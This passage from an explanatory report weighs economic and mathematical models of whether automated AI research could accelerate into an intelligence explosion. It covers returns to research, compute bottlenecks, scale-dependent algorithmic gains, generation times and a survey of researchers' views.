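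He then estimates how much research work consists of tasks of each length. In METR's collection, tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer, and he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks, the ones in his sample that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. When he includes all tasks longer than an hour, the horizon has much less effect, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, which much real research lacks.

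If the estimate is taken literally, people would be left with about 1% of their current work after five doublings of the horizon, which would take less than two years at the recent pace. That is hard to reconcile with the view of OpenAI's safety researchers, who credit people with all the main ideas behind its latest models. Choosing what to investigate may be difficult for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

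### The results of Tadepalli's simulations

Efficiency returns come to only 1.07. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
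| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose, which are based on old, noisy data. He is more confident that efficiency, rather than capability, is the likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

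Better data on efficiency progress would be especially valuable. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove only 24%.

The model also has gaps that more data on these inputs would not fill. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) discusses how this need could prevent runaway progress. In the model, AI also never takes over the last human tasks. If AI came to choose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task, although Tadepalli notes that such superhuman judgement is central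 to some forecasts of an explosion.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of efficiency progress vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. The last column of this table divides each growth rate by Tadepalli's estimate that research staff at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold a year.

| What researchers estimated | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
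| Compute to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |
| All stages of AI development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.46 |
| All stages of AI development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.68 |

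Tadepalli combined the four estimates at the top of the table and gave half the weight to the one for the compute needed to run models, because that compute determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. But this estimate covers only a few open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90% interval is a factor of 1.5 to 6.8 a year. The researchers also inferred it from prices, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but they also reflect profit margins and the extra compute that companies use to train small models to imitate large ones.

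The very low estimate in the fourth row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that help large models more than small ones, and the gains that didn't depend on scale came to only 2.6-fold.

If a new design saves 50% of the compute on a small model and 95% on a huge one, part of the apparent progress in software comes from building larger models. In a loop where training compute stopped growing, researchers would keep the savings they had already made, but improvements of this kind would stop becoming more valuable. The true rate with fixed compute may well lie between the low estimate and the others, because models are already very large and researchers could still find new methods that suit their present size.

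The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli measures it by counting staff. If he also counted the compute used in experiments, research effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year, and his estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. He also compares staff growth since late 2022 with some efficiency estimates that go back to 2012, so the periods don't match.

### Measuring the loop as it is now

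Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback, with people still doing much of the research, is strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three links:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. From Epoch's data, they estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With *r* at 1, those 4.5 points must also double research productivity to keep progress going, or roughly 15% per point.

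They estimate from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency then raises research productivity by a factor of only about 1.5, for a feedback strength of about 0.6. They think this figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

In a note on the work, METR calls this calibration "very loose". Its weakest part is the estimate of the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also the hardest part to measure. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that greatly increased total research effort without an equal rise in efficiency, *r* is below 1.

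Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. If a company keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate, feedback of strength *f* eventually multiplies its pace of progress by 1/(1 − *f*), the same formula as in the sum at the start. At *f* = 0.6, progress would settle at 2.5 times the pace without feedback.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI could keep getting better at coding, mathematics and optimising its own training, where a program can check the results, while improving much more slowly at law or management. An explosion in AI efficiency might therefore have surprisingly little effect on the rest of the economy, at least at first.

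### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses feedback strength as a "reproduction number", with the same threshold of 1:

reproduction number = (research gain × share passed on) / rise in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity by 3%, but half the gain is lost because some of the work fails its tests or never reaches the next model. If the same improvement also makes further progress 1% harder, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 1, or 1.5, and the improvement grows with each cycle. If only a quarter of the gain were passed on, the number would be 0.75 and the effect would fade.

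In the simple growth equation, where AI does all the research and nothing is lost, the reproduction number equals λ/β, so Burtsev's condition is closely related to the economists'. His version shows more clearly why fast progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining progress. Doubling the staff speeds up research, but in his basic model it doesn't change the reproduction number. A laboratory can also pass the threshold while progress is still slow.

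The reproduction number can later fall back below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it rises only slightly above 1 and soon drops, yet AI still reaches his threshold for general competence after 13 years instead of 24. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these are not forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts". For instance, if a training routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the routine's speed, however good it becomes at improving such routines.

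Feedback between laboratories can also sustain improvement. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, 0.4 units at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit they start with. A measurement inside one company, such as METR's study of Anthropic, could miss this effect between laboratories.

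### Why the estimates disagree

Naam is the most sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put the feedback strength between 0.1 and 0.2. By the formula above, feedback that weak would eventually speed up progress by only 11–25%.

Most of the disagreement becomes clearer if we split feedback strength into two parts:

feedback strength = *r* × percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in efficiency

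| | *r* | Rise in research effort | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 1–4 | 1%, because AI does all the research | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | Close to 1% in the long run, if capability keeps up | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | About 0.6%, with research partly automated | 0.6 |
| Naam | No separate figure | No separate figure | 0.1–0.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues disagree with Eth and Davidson less than the last column suggests, because they describe the loop as it is now, while Eth and Davidson describe it after full automation. As AI takes over more of the work, the 0.6% should rise towards 1%, and the feedback strength would then be close to *r*. Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at 1 and Tadepalli puts it at 1.07, so both calculations end up almost exactly at the threshold, where small errors in the data are enough to change the answer.

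Naam also disagrees about what happens after automation. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks it would still face diminishing returns, and that runaway progress would need a major conceptual breakthrough. In terms of the equation, he expects *r* to remain below 1 even when AI does all the research. His evidence about how often OpenAI's agents fail on long tasks is relevant to how much of the research AI can do today, but we can infer little about *r* from it, because *r* depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

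His view is still reasonable, because several of the published estimates are consistent with *r* below 1. It is also reasonable to accept all his evidence about today's agents and expect acceleration once they improve. To settle the question, laboratories would have to publish how much compute their new methods save at a fixed scale and how much research effort went into finding those methods.

### What AI researchers think

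For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only one or two rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

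Their doubts resemble the weak points in the models. Eleven mentioned limited compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can already produce plenty of both. A PhD student added that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them in advance.

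Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier predictions of failure proved wrong. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial reason to encourage the belief. Academics face pressures too. One interviewee said that a person could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject at a university.

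The 25 are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen partly through personal contacts. They used Claude to sort many of the answers into categories, and they told participants that an intelligence explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human help. The equation gives exponential growth when *r* is exactly 1, and each doubling then takes as long as the last, so a researcher could expect an explosion in that sense without expecting the doublings to come faster.

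## Bottlenecks and the time each cycle takes

A feedback loop can have returns to research well above 1 and still stall, because the growth equation leaves out the other resources researchers need and the time each improvement takes to start helping. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But training a leading model can take three months or more, and testing ideas for it requires a lot of chips.

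### Can researchers replace compute?

Suppose better software gives a laboratory 100 times as many AI researchers, but the compute for their experiments stays the same. How much faster the research goes depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Tadepalli's σ was also an elasticity of substitution, but between research tasks.

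If we write *s* for this elasticity and give the two inputs equal weight, the standard formula is

research effort = (½ × compute^((*s*−1)/*s*) + ½ × labour^((*s*−1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s*−1))

When *s* is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(compute × labour). With compute fixed, it gives these increases in research effort:

| Increase in researchers | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
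| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When *s* is above 1, researchers can replace compute well enough that progress still accelerates if *r* > 1. When *s* is exactly 1, *r* must be above 2 in this example, because labour has only half the weight. When *s* is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, in which case a fixed team of people could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

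They tried to estimate *s* from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. From this they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that scarce compute need not prevent an explosion.

However, experiments may have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the leading models. Although each calculation had become cheaper, these experiments had become so large that their cost rose faster than wages. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing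 without extra experiments.

Both estimates are uncertain, partly because they rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as the final training runs. The level of this ratio doesn't affect the elasticity, but changes in it over the years would. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

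The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A value just below 1 might make little practical difference. At 0.89, the formula above gives a ceiling of about 300 times the original research effort, and 1,000 times as many researchers would raise effort about 16-fold.

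### Improvements that depend on scale

Laboratories could rely on small experiments if improvements worked equally well at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer methods. Most of the changes they tried, such as a better optimiser, seemed to save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

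The main exception was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM needed to reach an easy target loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute typical of a notable model in 2023, and found that transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimate that a better balance between model size and training text, the change Hoffmann's team made with Chinchilla, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. The improvements that didn't depend on scale contributed the factor of 2.6 mentioned earlier. In the latest version of the paper, the total is about 3,360, which replaces the 6,930 given earlier. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account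 for 88% of the new total. With the compute of a small experiment, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The broad conclusion is more reliable, because the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the measured difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller. But the study stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the later reasoning models.

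If future improvements also depend on scale, a laboratory short of compute will have trouble finding them. A new design might save 5% of the compute in a small test and 50% in a full-sized model. It might even make small models worse. An AI researcher limited to small experiments would probably discard it.

Small improvements also save less together than separate tests suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from individual changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes had savings of a factor of only 7.9. An agent that collects dozens of small changes overnight could overestimate its progress by multiplying their separate savings.

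### How AI researchers could use less compute

Chan and colleagues, who include several well-known advocates of taking an intelligence explosion seriously, call the evidence on compute mixed. They point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they think further research could improve these predictions. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and choose better ideas to test.

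In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion, because extra researchers would still run out of experiments, only later. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to avoid the bottleneck altogether.

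These replies are most convincing for work where a small test gives a reliable answer, such as making a model cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with such work than with new architectures, which are expensive to test. But according to Gundlach's evidence, most of the past gains came from a new architecture.

A company can also buy more chips if better models bring in more money. That would ease the bottleneck, but the acceleration would then depend on adding more compute and on how fast factories can make the chips.

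Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can get around this where a program can check their answers, as in coding, mathematics and much of AI research.

### Improvement in rounds

Even with plenty of chips and data, a model can't help with research until someone has trained it. Ord shows that this delay changes what kinds of growth are possible. He calls the length of one cycle the "generation time".

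Many models of self-improvement ignore it and treat growth as smooth:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*p*

*A* is the system's ability, or its efficiency in the models described earlier. (Ord calls the exponent *r*, but this report uses *p* because *r* already stands for returns to research.) If *p* is 1, ability grows exponentially. If *p* is above 1, ability passes every finite level before a certain date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. In the growth equation, *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1.

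The smooth equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Suppose *p* is 2, *k* is 1 and ability starts at 1, with time in years. The equation then gives infinite ability after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, ability rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, and then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next four. Ability still grows extremely fast, but it is finite in every year.

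Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, ability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- An endless series of rounds takes a finite total time.
- The gains from those rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the rounds take an infinite total time, only a finite number of them can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability never rises above a fixed ceiling. Both conditions are therefore necessary. They are also sufficient together. If both hold, the whole endless series ends by some date, and for any level of ability, some round that ends before that date takes the system past it.

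If either condition fails, the other can't make up for it. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, and each round multiplies ability by 2^*A*. If ability starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the rounds take forever and there is no asymptote. In another example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to ability. These rounds shorten only slightly faster than those in the first example, but their total time is finite, and ability becomes infinite after about 101 years.

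Rising growth rates are therefore poor evidence that ability is approaching a vertical asymptote. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and continued in this pattern, it would outgrow any exponential but remain finite on every date.

An asymptote also depends on how one measures ability, so it needn't mean unlimited intelligence. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes on some set of tasks becomes infinite if the system stops making them. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite while a model still lacked important skills.

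### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In Solomonoff's 1985 speed argument, AI designers double processor speed in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in 6 months, and so on. The argument meets both conditions because speed grows without limit and all the doublings happen within 4 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double each round. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

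Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, however fast the designers think.

| Doublings | Speed | Time taken without a floor | Time taken with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 16 times | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 months | 48 months |
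| 10 | About 1,000 times | 47.95 months | 63 months |
| 20 | About a million times | 48 months, less about two minutes | 93 months |

The two cases are identical for the first four doublings. After that, the floor keeps every round at three months, so speed grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, which is eight times the original pace.

With real chips, the minimum time per cycle would be much longer. If making and installing them takes two years even when the design is instant, as in the earlier example, Solomonoff's loop starts at that minimum and never speeds up.

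Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would start as exponential, at the pace of human research. It would accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the rounds. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, progress would be exponential again, but much faster. It would finally level off as the system approached some limit on ability.

### What sets the floor

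Some cycles, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, can take only seconds or minutes. But the harness is only a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. At the other extreme, he thinks a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades.

Training runs fall in between and are probably the most important delay for software. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a year of progress takes five weeks, which is less time than a single three-month training run. To reach that pace, a company would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, or make the runs much shorter. Chan and colleagues say that post-training can do the first and more efficient training methods can do the second, but that it is unclear how far either can go. Companies may also prefer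 to use more efficient methods to train a more capable model in the same time.

Evaluation takes time too. Before a laboratory relies on a new model for research, it has to find out whether the model is better and whether it is safe to use. If the test is a research project that includes a week of training, it takes at least a week, however fast the model runs. Tests in the outside world can be slower still, because biologists have to wait for cells to grow and forecasters for events to happen.

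Burtsev counts evaluation, training and deployment as part of the cycle, and shows that the cycle's length limits how fast feedback can amplify an improvement. With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect of a small extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, which is about fivefold a year if cycles take three months and 1.5-fold if they take a year. More staff or compute can bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise it. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

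### Fast progress without an asymptote

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the one before, progress would be faster than exponential even if every generation took the same time. Ord considers this kind of growth much easier to achieve than a vertical asymptote.

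He also warns that progress could be dangerous even without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A company three months ahead of a rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of present-day research. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, unless AI sped up their work as well.
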